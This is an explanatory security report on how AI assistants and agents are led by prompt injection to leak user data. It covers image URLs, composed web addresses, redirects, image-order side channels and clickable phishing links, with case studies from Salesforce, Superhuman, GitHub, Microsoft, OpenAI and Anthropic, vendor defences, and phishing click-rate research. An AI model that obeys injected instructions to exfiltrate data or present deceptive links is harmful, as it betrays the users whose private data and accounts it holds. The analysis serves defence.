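Bing Chat's 2023 list of four domains included www.bing.com, through which data leaked in 2026. Microsoft owned that domain and the product depended on it, so it would have looked like the safest entry. Taler recommends a better test than ownership, which is to treat any listed domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a potential route for data theft.

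**Agentforce.** Salesforce's Agentforce agents read customer records. Some of those records come from forms that anybody can fill in on a company's website, so a stranger can put text in front of the agent. Salesforce's policy blocked images from unknown domains, but one of the domains it permitted had expired. Noma Security, which found the flaw, bought the domain and received the data there. It paid $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma told Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of the software, that without this gap the theft "would have been impossible". That supports the policy, which had otherwise worked. However, the list became unsafe without anyone editing it, because a permitted domain's registration lapsed and anyone could buy it.

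Salesforce took back the domain and, from 8 September 2025, also enforced a rule called Trusted URLs. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that under this rule an administrator must approve any outside address that an agent writes or calls. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Salesforce's web app replaces every unapproved address with a placeholder before it displays the answer, whether the address belongs to an image, a link or the styling of the page. This also removes links to fake login pages, but it does not restrict the agent's other tools, for which PromptArmor recommends human approval.

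Under the rule, agents cannot link to outside manuals or feedback forms, or show images from other sites, until a customer's administrator adds the right domains. Administrators can save effort with a wildcard entry, which covers all of a site's subdomains, but PromptArmor advises against wildcards that cover sites where strangers can post material. Entries also apply to a customer's whole Salesforce system, so an address approved for another purpose becomes available to the agents too.

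The email app **Superhuman** also had a list, which included docs.google.com, where Google hosts shared documents. Google hosts its online forms at the same address, and a form can accept an answer written into the web address itself. By convention, the kind of request that loads an image should only retrieve something, but here it also submitted a form. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the browser tried to load a supposed image and, in doing so, submitted the contents of the user's emails to the attacker's form.

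PromptArmor reported this on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features the following Monday and deployed its first proper repair on Tuesday. It made further repairs, the last on 11 January 2026, a day before PromptArmor published its findings. Disabling the features before repairing them is a good model for other vendors, because a company can remove a function in a day, while a repair that preserves it may take weeks.

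The lesson did not spread quickly. *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how PromptArmor got emails out of OpenAI's agent Codex in April, three months after the publication, with an image that submitted a Google form. OpenAI has since fixed that too. Salesforce's guide to approving outside sources, *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, uses docs.google.com as its example. That entry makes sense for a company that keeps its documents there, and the guide does not tell administrators to allow images from the site. But an administrator who did allow them would create the same gap that PromptArmor found in Superhuman.

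A company that maintains such a list must therefore check whether each entry's server forwards requests, whether strangers can store or collect data there, and who will own the domain next year. Large, reputable sites often fail the first two checks because they offer so many services. A domain that serves only the company's own fixed images is much less risky.

### When another app opens the message

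Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent leaked data in May 2026, though no faulty list was involved. It usually asked for approval, but not before sending its own user an email or Teams message. These messages could leak data even though the user already had access to everything the agent might put in them. When the user opened one in Teams or Outlook, the app requested any outside images in it, and the data went with the request.

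PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows how much this could expose. Cowork could obtain download links that worked for anyone, so an attacker who received one could fetch the whole file. The hostile text was five lines in a file of instructions that the user had found online and given to the agent. The attack worked in all five trials, though that is too few to estimate a reliable success rate. It also worked on Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the models available in Cowork, which leaked more documents because it searched more thoroughly than the default setting.

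PromptArmor treats this as a design risk and describes no fix by Microsoft. It advises administrators to block downloads of sensitive files. This makes the stolen links useless, but it is a drastic way to stop an image leak, because employees can then view the files only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel. Microsoft could stop the leak with much less disruption by removing outside images from whatever the agent sends, or by asking for approval of those messages as well. Removing the images would be more reliable, because a user asked to approve a note to themselves would probably not look for an invisible picture in it.

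Link previews in Slack pose the same problem. The agent's developer may have secured the agent's own chat window, but the text can end up in an app that somebody else built. A restriction has to apply either to the text before it leaves or to every app that might display it, and the developer can usually control only the text.

### Why GitHub switched images off

GitHub's Copilot Chat answers programmers' questions about code, including code in private projects. In 2024 GitHub fixed an image leak in the version for the VS Code editor by blocking images from untrusted domains, a fix Willison recommended to anyone building a similar product. The version on GitHub's website had stronger protection. Its policy allowed images only from domains GitHub owned, and outside images had to pass through the signed proxy. The model could not create a working proxy address because it could not produce the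 signature.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how one of the company's researchers, Omer Mayraz, got data out anyway in June 2025. GitHub would sign image addresses for anyone, in advance. The proxy guaranteed that GitHub had approved each address, but it could not guarantee that the selection of images was innocent. If an attacker has k images approved beforehand, and the assistant shows n of them in an order that depends on private data, the requests can carry up to

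n × log₂ k

bits of information. With 32 images and 1,000 requests, that comes to 5,000 bits, or about 600 characters of text. This is slow compared with a leak that puts whole emails into one address, but a password or a cloud key is short. Mayraz extracted the description of an unrepaired security flaw from a private project, and also the results of a search for cloud keys.

GitHub had completely disabled images in Copilot Chat by 14 August 2025, according to Legit Security, which reported the flaw. SecurityWeek describes the fix more narrowly, as a ban on using the proxy to leak information. If Legit Security's account is right, attackers can no longer leak data through the order of images, because no images load. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT similarly disables images.

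The decision was probably easier for GitHub than it would have been for Microsoft in 2023, because programmers mostly want text and code from an assistant, not pictures. GitHub's rule is also stricter than Google's rule for Gemini, which concerns external images. This matters because the proxy that leaked the data was on GitHub's own domain. Blocking external images is a complete defence only if none of the company's own servers will fetch or reveal anything for an outsider.

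Switching off images did not make Copilot Chat immune to hostile text, because some attacks don't depend on images. Mayraz's earlier tests included two such attacks. Private code could leak through an ordinary link if the user clicked on it, and hidden text could make the assistant recommend a malicious software package.

### The precedent in email

Email had a milder version of this problem long before chat assistants existed. Advertisers and spammers put tiny remote images, known as tracking pixels, in their messages. Loading the image reveals to the sender that the recipient has opened the message, when they opened it, and from what network address. Mozilla's Thunderbird and the traditional desktop version of Outlook block remote images by default and let the reader load them with a click. In 2013, Gmail instead began showing images automatically through Google's own proxy.

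Email programs that block images have been in use for a long time, which suggests that people will put up with missing pictures. The loss should be easier to bear in a chat window, where most answers are text, than in email, where newsletters and receipts are full of pictures. But email readers who want to see a newsletter properly learn to press the button that loads the images out of habit, without thinking about who will receive the request.

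Gmail's solution works less well for AI assistants. The sender of a newsletter chooses the address of a tracking pixel before sending the message, so the address can identify the recipient but cannot contain the recipient's other emails, which the sender has never seen. Hiding the reader's network address therefore removes much of what the pixel would reveal. A model, however, writes an image address after reading the user's private data, and can include that data in the address. If the proxy forwards the address, the attacker gets the data regardless of whose server made the request. The proxy is therefore too weak a protection for an assistant unless it also refuses addresses that the model has composed.

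Email programs that block images commonly make an exception for senders the reader trusts, which is sensible when the danger comes from strangers. But an agent such as Copilot Cowork acts with the user's own permissions and may be following a stranger's instructions when it writes. The sender's identity is therefore no reason to load the images in a message that an agent wrote.

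## Web addresses the agent opens itself

Most chat answers don't need outside images, but many agents need to open web pages. An agent that compares insurance policies, for example, has to visit the insurers' sites. Each request sends the full address to a server, and the model could put the user's private data in an address it writes. A developer can still let the agent browse but restrict it to addresses that came from somewhere other than the model.

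Agents often lack any such rule. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that the usual frameworks for building agents grant permission one tool at a time. A user who approves a web search tool approves every address that the agent later requests with it. The user is also unlikely to notice a leak, because interfaces tend to shorten addresses, which hides the parameters that would contain the private data. Filters that block unreadable strings raise many false alarms, because ordinary websites also fill their parameters with such strings.

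### Why a list of reputable sites falls short

One rule is to let the agent open pages only on well-known sites. This stops the simplest attacks, since an attacker's own server won't be on the list of allowed sites. OpenAI considered this rule for ChatGPT and found it inadequate, partly because of redirects and partly because the web is so large.

A server can answer a request with another address instead of a page, and the browser then requests that address automatically. Sites do this when a page has moved, or to count clicks. If the agent's software checks only the first address, a link to a listed site can lead to the attacker's. Tenable (2025) found this flaw in ChatGPT. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave each search result an address on bing.com that forwarded the reader to the real site. OpenAI's check approved anything on bing.com, so it approved these links wherever they led.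 Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not fixed the flaw when Tenable published its advisory.

Developers can close this gap by checking every address in the redirect chain, but this will also block legitimate links that pass through an unlisted forwarding service.

Like lists for images, lists for browsing fail when an outsider can collect data on a permitted domain. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger found that OpenAI's check approved a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage and read the log of requests to it. He recommended that OpenAI publish its list of safe domains and let companies manage their own. Willison reports that the default list in Google's Antigravity included a site that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there. Willison (2026) describes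 a similar gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Its list included Anthropic's service for developers, so an attacker with an account there could have the agent upload the user's files to that account.

OpenAI's other objection to a list of approved sites is that people visit many sites besides the most popular ones. A short list would block sites such as local newspapers and small shops, but each site added to the list may create another way for data to leak. The software could instead ask the user about each unlisted site, but OpenAI expects people to get used to clicking through frequent warnings.

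Domain lists are also easy to get wrong. An older edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a manual for developers who build products on Claude, warns that some letters in other alphabets look identical to Latin ones, so a false domain name can pass for a familiar one. It advises developers to check their lists for such characters.

### OpenAI's rule: only addresses that are already public

In January 2026 OpenAI described a rule that ignores the reputation of the site and considers the exact address. It also published a technical paper on the method, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The rule works as follows:

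1. A crawler, a program that scans public pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that address in the crawler's records.
3. If the records contain the exact address, the agent opens it. The same goes for an image.
4. If they don't, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning.

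The warning is titled "Check this link is safe". It explains that OpenAI has not verified the link and that opening it may share data from the conversation with another site. It also shows the address, which the user can copy or open.

The rule appears to have one exception. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger believes ChatGPT treats any address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of that chat.

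The protection comes from the crawler recording web addresses without any information from the current conversation. A news article, for example, has the same address for every reader. If hostile text gets the model to add the user's email address to the end, the result is a new web address, which the crawler could have recorded only if somebody had already published it with the email address included. OpenAI therefore says only that a recorded address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data.

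An exact match also removes most of the danger from redirects. The redirecting server can pass on only data it receives or already has, so if the first address contains nothing private, the second won't either, unless the agent is logged in to that site and the site adds something from the user's account.

The main drawback is that no crawler can record every harmless address. A railway's website may put the stations and date into the address of a timetable search, and perhaps nobody has published the address for next Tuesday's journey. The crawler may also have missed a page that went up this morning, and it cannot reach pages that require a login. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often agents encounter such addresses, so it is hard to judge how disruptive the rule is.

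By March 2026 OpenAI was calling the mechanism Safe Url. OpenAI says it is designed to detect when the assistant would send a third party something it had learned in the conversation. The rule works like an allow-list, not the content filter this description suggests, because the software looks up the address and does not need to recognise private data. It holds back every unrecorded address, so it stops more harmless requests than a good filter would.

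When the software holds back an address, the strength of the protection depends on whether it sends the agent elsewhere or shows the user a warning. Sending the agent elsewhere firmly blocks the address. A warning asks the user for confirmation, so it works only if the user understands what the address contains. OpenAI says it shows people the information that the agent would send, which is much more useful than a shortened address.

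### One guarantee, and four things OpenAI does not promise

OpenAI claims the rule guarantees only that the agent will not quietly leak the user's data through the address itself when it fetches something. The guarantee does not cover leaks that occur when the user sees the warning and opens the link anyway, or data that the agent sends by another route, such as an email.

OpenAI then lists four things that the rule does not automatically guarantee:

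- that the content of a page is trustworthy
- that a site won't try to manipulate the user
- that a page contains no misleading or harmful instructions
- that browsing is safe in every possible sense.

These exclusions exist because the rule blocks one way for data to leave but doesn't keep hostile pages from reaching the model. Anyone can publish a page and wait for a crawler to find it, after which the agent may open it automatically. Instructions on the page could then lead the model to use the agent's other tools, and false claims on it could end up in the agent's answer. Rehberger makes the same point about the paper, which addresses how data leaves and not prompt injection itself.

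### Anthropic's rule: only addresses that somebody supplied

Anthropic forbids Claude to compose addresses too, but its software checks them against the conversation instead of a public index. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, in the edition that covers Claude Opus 4.8, the tool opens an address only if it has already appeared in one of these places:

- a message from the user
- the result of a tool that runs in the developer's own software
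- the results of an earlier web search or fetch.

The tool rejects addresses that Claude generates and addresses output by code Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. Without the second restriction, Claude could easily evade the first by writing a program that puts private data into an address and prints it. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data each one can carry.

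Anthropic warns in its manual that this protection leaves "residual risk", and it tells developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers who worry about leaks can switch the tool off, limit the number of fetches or restrict it to certain domains.

When Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, Willison thought its most protective rule was the ban on addresses composed by the model, because common attacks involve getting the model to build an address containing the stolen data. He was less happy with the list of places an address may come from. Many products paste outside material, such as an incoming email, into what the software labels a user message, so the tool would treat a stranger's link as if the user had supplied it.

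That weakness is central to this approach, because the protection depends on who is allowed to supply addresses. OpenAI encountered the problem first, when ChatGPT had a rule much like Anthropic's. *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, says that ChatGPT would open addresses only exactly as it had received them and refused to add parameters. Radware still extracted data, because the attacker could supply the addresses. OpenAI responded by narrowing the rule. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), a news report from January, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user provided it directly in the chat.

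Six months later a researcher, Ayush Paul, found the equivalent gap in Claude's chat app. Claude could open addresses that the user had entered or the search tool had returned, but it could also open links on pages it had already fetched, so a hostile page could supply its own addresses. Willison (2026) explains that he had been impressed by the app's design, which he had understood to allow only the first two kinds of address. Anthropic fixed this leak, mentioned earlier, by stopping Claude from following links on fetched pages. The company said it had already identified the problem internally, and paid Paul no reward.

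The fix can stop Claude from following links from page to page, as people normally do when they browse. Someone who asks Claude to work through an online manual from its table of contents may have to paste in the link to each chapter, or hope that a search returns it. OpenAI's rule is less restrictive here because an agent can follow any link that the crawler has recorded.

### Three addresses under three rules

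Suppose a user named Sam asks an agent about heat pumps. A search returns an article, and a comment below it contains a hostile instruction for the agent to add Sam's email address to the article's web address and open the altered address. Later, Sam types in the web address of a page on a small club's site.

Let *u* be the address that the agent wants to open. *L* is a list of permitted domains, *C* is the set of addresses that the crawler has recorded, *T* is the set that the user has typed, and *R* is the set that the search tool has returned. Anthropic's rule appears here in the stricter form that followed the July fix, without the tools that a developer might add. The agent opens *u* automatically when:

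- **Domain list:** the domain of *u* is in *L*
- **Public index:** *u* is in *C* or *T*
- **Supplied addresses:** *u* is in *T* or *R*

In this example, the news site is on the domain list but the club's site is not, and the crawler has recorded the article but not the club's page.

| Address | Domain list | Public index | Supplied addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article: `news.example/heat-pumps` | Opens | Opens, because the crawler recorded it | Opens, because the search returned it |
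| The article with Sam's email added: `news.example/heat-pumps?reader=sam@mail.example` | Opens, and the news site receives Sam's email address | Does not open automatically; the agent tries another site or Sam sees a warning | Blocked |
| The page Sam typed: `club.example/minutes` | Blocked | Opens, because Sam typed it | Opens, because Sam typed it |

In this example, the domain list blocks a page that Sam clearly wanted. It also lets the email address out, because it checks only the domain and the model can write anything in the rest of the web address. The attacker then gets the email address only if the news site forwards requests or shows them to outsiders.

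The other two rules check the whole address against a set of addresses that the model can't add to just by writing something. They differ on pages whose addresses Sam didn't provide. If the article links to a study on another public site, the public-index rule lets the agent open the study, provided the crawler has recorded it. The supplied-addresses rule doesn't, unless a search also returns the study or Sam pastes in the link. If a page is too new for the crawler, only the supplied-addresses rule may allow it, since a search might find it first.

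Neither rule handles pasted text well. If Sam copies a stranger's whole email into the chat and asks for a summary, the links in it would presumably count as Sam's own, because the software can't determine who wrote each line of a message. A stricter product could exempt an address only if the user entered it by itself, but users would then see more warnings when they paste in a reading list.

The model could also leak private data through the search tool, because it writes the search queries. This risk is smaller because the query goes to the search provider and not directly to the attacker. OpenAI still applies Safe Url to searches in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many pages to answer one question.

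Developers can combine these rules. Anthropic's tool can apply a domain list on top of its own rule, so that an address must pass both tests. Willison considers this much stronger, provided that nobody could use any listed domain to collect data, which he calls "a tricky proposition". The combination suits an agent that answers questions from a company's own manuals, but it would be too restrictive for one that does general research.

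### What can still leak, and where the rule is missing

Even if the agent can open only permitted addresses, its choice among them can itself carry a little information.

Rehberger described this weakness in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper. To reduce it, he suggests that the software either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it if the agent asks again, or refuse to let the agent visit the same address twice in a session. Neither measure would stop the leak entirely. Anthropic's tool already stores copies of pages to save time, which may help, but Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, in an edition that covers Claude Fable 5, describes a setting that lets developers bypass them. Limiting the number of fetches should also help, though it would protect long documents better than short secrets such as a login code. Anthropic sets no limit by default. Willison notes that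 OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode goes further by limiting the outbound requests that could carry data away.

*ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* presents this history as a cycle in which a company blocks an attack and a simple change revives it. That fairly describes how the flaws came to light, but the later attacks are more limited. In 2023 a single request could carry a summary of the whole conversation. Under a rule that forbids composed addresses, an attacker can leak data only through the choice among addresses that already exist, which reveals far less per request. Rehberger similarly calls OpenAI's measure "a significant improvement" and says that attacks now have to be more complex, but he does not consider the problem solved.

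His remaining worry is that a company with a good rule may still release products that lack it, because the developers of a new product may not know that the rule exists. OpenAI's first check, from 2023, was missing from its apps for Mac and iPhone. Safe Url now covers bookmarks and the pages that the agent opens in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. It also covers the pages that Deep Research visits. Two other ChatGPT features, Canvas and Apps, let the agent create and use small programs. These run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can detect unexpected communications and prompt the user for consent.

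Codex seems to have been an exception. In April 2026, an image address carried emails out of that agent. The public-index rule would have held the address back, because no independent crawler could have recorded it. OpenAI had announced the rule in January, but Codex apparently did not yet apply it to images.

Anthropic's July fix may have a similar limit. The undated edition of its manual that covers Claude Fable 5 still lists the results of earlier fetches as a permitted source of addresses. If that edition is current, the stricter rule protects users of Anthropic's own chat app, but products that other companies build on Claude may still open addresses found in a fetched page.

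## Links a person clicks: phishing research and the removal of links

An agent that is not allowed to open a web address can still show it to the user as a link. If the user clicks it, the user's browser sends the request, so a rule that covers only the agent's requests does not apply.

A link that a person clicks can do harm in two ways. Its address may carry the user's data to whoever runs the server, or the page it opens may deceive the user. Microsoft lists these separately, with clickable links among the routes by which stolen data can leave and sending phishing links among the unwanted actions an agent might take. In its example of the latter, hostile text tricks an agent into emailing phishing links to the user's colleagues. Because the emails come from the user's account, they pass the usual checks for forged senders.

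A rule that stops one of these dangers can easily miss the other. Suppose hostile text makes an assistant show its user, Sam, one of two made-up links:

| | `attacker.example/news?reader=sam@mail.example` | `sams-bank.example/login` |
|---|---|---|
| What a click does | Sends Sam's email address to the attacker's server, which may return a harmless article | Opens a copy of a bank's login page |
| A check that the address is already public | Stops the link, because nobody has published this address | Lets the link through if a crawler has recorded the page |
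| A check against known phishing pages | Lets the link through, because the page itself deceives nobody | Stops the link if somebody has reported the page |

A developer who wants to keep links therefore needs a separate defense against each danger. Removing links addresses both, at least for users who would have clicked a link but done nothing more. The amount of protection depends on how often people click.

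### How often people click

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who send people imitation phishing emails and count the clicks. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early test of AI-written spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. For half of the participants, a program searched the web for personal details and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on them. Every email contained a link unique to its recipient, so the researchers' server could record who had clicked.

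| Source of the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with corrections by people | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured 54% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 35% to 71%. The gap between the spam and the other emails is too large to be chance, but the difference between AI alone and AI with human help amounts to less than one person's click. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding and colleagues report the same rates and add that the sample was too small to compare different models.

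The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote a separate email to each person. The equal rates therefore aren't evidence that the AI matched an expert who had looked up each target.

In 2025 two of these researchers worked with the news agency Reuters on a test with older people, which Heiding and Lermen (2025) describe in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each of them one to three emails written by chatbots. Twelve people (11%) clicked, which is 4.5% of the 268 emails sent. According to the Reuters report, which the trade magazine Carrier Management (2025) republished, five of the nine different emails drew clicks.

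This test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether a person would have written more convincing emails or whether younger people would have clicked less. Heiding and Lermen think the test understates the danger, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within a few days. One man who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, told them he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

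*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger experiment, which targeted 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its regular security training. Small AI models wrote a profile and then an email for staff who had information about them online. A senior researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, spending five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each. Other staff received a generic email.

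| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the emails that AI personalised, because for that group they divide by emails sent.

In this test the human expert did far better than the AI, though the AI emails cost about three cents each. The AI emails came from small open models that are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed.

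Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate. That seems too high, because the personalised emails went only to staff with information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. About 600 staff with information online also received a generic email, and they clicked at rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the email and how much information was online. Among comparable staff, personalisation seems to have multiplied the click rate by about one and a half to two.

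More information about a person did not make the AI emails more effective. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the emails, about half the rate of the other staff. The models tended to paraphrase a long profile and lose the concrete details that make a message convincing.

The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rates. It also let the emails past its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on their attacks. Czybik and colleagues conclude that the most reliable protection is technical controls that limit the damage after a click.

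### What a click does and does not measure

The same kind of email drew clicks from 54% of people in one university study and 10.4% in another, so a developer can't rely on a single figure to predict how many users will click on a bad link. The pretext matters as much as the audience. *Breaking Bad Email Habits (2026)*, a review of phishing research, describes an experiment in which researchers sent eight versions of an email to 7,225 undergraduates. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration.

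A click also means something different for each of the two dangers. Let c be the share of people who click, and s the share of those who then give up something of value, such as a password. The share of people harmed is:

- **c**, if the address carries their data, because the request completes the leak
- **c × s**, if the page has to deceive them.

If 10% of people click a link and a fifth of those type in a password, a link that carries data harms 10% of people and a fake login page harms 2%. The experiments by Heiding, Czybik and their colleagues measured only the click rate, because their links led to a survey or an explanation, where nobody could enter a password. Their results apply directly to links that carry data but overstate how many people a fake login page would harm.

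A person who clicks a phishing link may still have to take further steps before losing anything, as in a case from September 2026. InternetUA's *Користувач втратив $2,1 млн після фішингового посилання з відповіді ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays the account of a man who says he lost about $2.1 million in cryptocurrency after asking ChatGPT where to exchange one token for another and following a link in the answer. He then connected his wallet to the site and approved a transaction that gave it unlimited permission to spend his tokens. He would have kept his money if he had stopped before either step. The story rests largely on his own word, though an independent investigator traced some of the transfers. When the investigator later asked ChatGPT the same question in several languages, the link did not appear.

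Not clicking does not prove that someone recognised a trick, since some people never open the email. Surveys measure what people say they would do. *Engineered Persuasion (2026)* showed people AI-written phishing messages, asked how they would respond, and called the answer "click intention" to distinguish it from observed clicking. People may well be more careful when a researcher asks them to consider a message than when they are clearing an inbox.

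### Links that come from an assistant

All of these experiments used email. No published experiment appears to have measured how often people click a malicious link in a chat assistant's answer.

eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Permiso found a way for a web page to make an attacker's content appear in ChatGPT's summary of the page. Nobody knows whether people are more likely to click a phishing link in such a summary than one in an email.

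Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a good argument in *Are You Sure?* that people expect trouble from an unsolicited email but, having asked an agent for help, think about whether the task is done rather than whether it is safe. To test how much people notice, the researchers secretly compromised agents and had 303 participants work with them. Each participant completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or answering email. None of the tasks tested whether people would click on a bad link.

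Afterwards Li and colleagues asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20% with a small reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, and on the smaller set the difference between reminder and alert is only three people. The study is therefore weak evidence that alerts work better than reminders. The evidence that most people miss the deception with either warning is much stronger, and only 2.7% of participants could correctly say what had gone wrong.

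*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do (2025)* gave 15 people advice from a good and a bad security chatbot and examined what they did with it. Both studies concern trust in an agent's work or advice, which may not extend fully to links. A user who hesitates to enter a password on an unfamiliar page may still hesitate after the assistant has recommended the page.

### When the assistant gives the wrong login page

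An assistant can also misdirect its user when nobody has attacked it. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The questions were ordinary ones, such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 97 different domains:

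| Domain in the answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Belonged to the right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Unregistered, parked or without content | 28 | 29% |
| Belonged to an unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

These addresses were the models' mistakes, and none led to a phishing site at the time. But a criminal could register an unclaimed domain and wait for a model to give it to the next person who asks.

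Netcraft asked a chatbot where to log in to various brands' sites, over several rounds of questions, and 34% of the different domains that came up didn't belong to the brand. That figure doesn't count how often each domain appeared, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that over a third of people who ask such a question might end up on the wrong site. If the model gave the right address in most answers and a new wrong one now and then, it would have produced a long list of wrong domains while misdirecting few people.

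In June 2026 Netcraft tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, four products that search the web. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports that malicious links appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 answers and made up 0.28% of the 20,706 links in those answers. The first link in one Copilot answer led to an imitation of the login page of Wells Fargo, an American bank.

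The 2025 test counted every domain that didn't belong to the brand, including empty ones, while the 2026 test counted only links to live sites that criminals controlled. The fall from 34% to 1.7% therefore doesn't mean that the problem has almost gone. Netcraft sells a service that finds and takes down criminals' sites, so it has an interest in the subject. Even so, 1.7% is a high rate for a question as common as where to log in to a bank.

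Chatbots make mistakes more often on shopping questions. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a test by the company Podqi with about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away. Podqi defines risky sites broadly, including shops that sell knock-off goods as well as sites that impersonate a retailer.

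These cases suggest that better resistance to prompt injection may not solve the problem of bad links. The scammer's page only has to look like a good answer to the question. It needn't contain any instructions to the model, so a filter that searches for injected instructions would find nothing.

For login pages, a developer could have the software replace the model's address with one from a maintained allow-list of official sites, though the list may be incomplete. Netcraft found that regional banks and credit unions fared worse than large brands, probably because training data contains less about them, and a short list would leave out the same institutions. When a site isn't on the list, the assistant could give no link and suggest that the user open the bank's own app.

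### Five ways to restrict links

Vendors can restrict links without removing them all. The measures differ in how much they leave to the user.

| Restriction | Against a link that carries data | Against a deceptive page |
|---|---|---|
| Redact links to sites known to be dangerous | Misses a server that nobody has reported | Stops reported pages and misses new ones |
| Show the address as plain text | Works unless the user copies the address | Works unless the user copies the address |
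| Display the full destination | Helps a user who notices the data in it | Helps a user who recognises a false domain |
| Show a warning page before the site opens | Works if the user turns back | Works if the user turns back |
| Make links inactive in one part of the answer | Stops clicks there, whatever the address | Stops clicks there, whatever the page |

Google's layered defence for Gemini redacts suspicious links, replacing them with a notice so the user can't click them. Users lose very little, because all other links still work. But the check relies on Google's list of dangerous sites rather than an allow-list, so an address gets through unless somebody has already reported it. In an example from Netcraft's 2025 report, Perplexity's top link for logging in to Wells Fargo led to a fake page that someone had built with Google's free website service. Google can hardly block its own domain,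 so the list has to identify the individual page.

A markdown link has a label that the user reads and an address that the browser opens, so a link labeled with a bank's name can lead somewhere else. If the software prints the address as plain text instead, the user sees the real address and has to copy it to visit the page. That is enough effort to stop an idle click, but a user who believes the assistant will probably copy the address anyway. The restriction is also easy to undo by accident, because many email and messaging programs turn any text that looks like an address back into a link. Nobody seems to have measured how many fewer people visit a page when its address is plain text, so any estimate of the benefit is a guess.

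**Showing the full destination** also exposes a false label, and it keeps the convenience of a click. But people may not be able to interpret the address they see. The fake page on Google's service had an address that began with a genuine Google domain. The address of the fake page that Copilot offered a year later misspelled "Wells Fargo", with the letter "s" in the wrong places, after the reassuring word "userportal". A careful reader would catch the misspelling. Data in an address may be harder to spot, because ordinary addresses contain unreadable strings. An email address would stand out among them, but an account number might not.

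OpenAI's warning page for unverified links does more than a displayed address, because the user has to decide whether to continue before the site opens. Such warnings may still have only a limited effect. Li and colleagues found that three quarters of the people who saw an interrupting alert still reported nothing unusual. However, those alerts were about an agent's work in general, while a warning about a particular link gives the user something specific to check.

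**Inactive links.** In 2025 the security researcher Adam Logue showed that hidden text in an office document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot collect the user's recent emails and then draw a diagram that looked like a login button. The button linked to an address that contained the contents of the emails. This attack used both dangers, since the deceptive appearance got the user to click and the click sent the data. Microsoft fixed it that September by removing working links from Copilot's diagrams.

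After the repair, no wording in a document can bring back the links in diagrams. Users lose almost nothing, since people rarely need to click on part of a diagram. But the repair does nothing about links in the text of an answer, which users have far more reason to want. Microsoft has also blocked some untrusted links in text, but it has not made all links there inactive.

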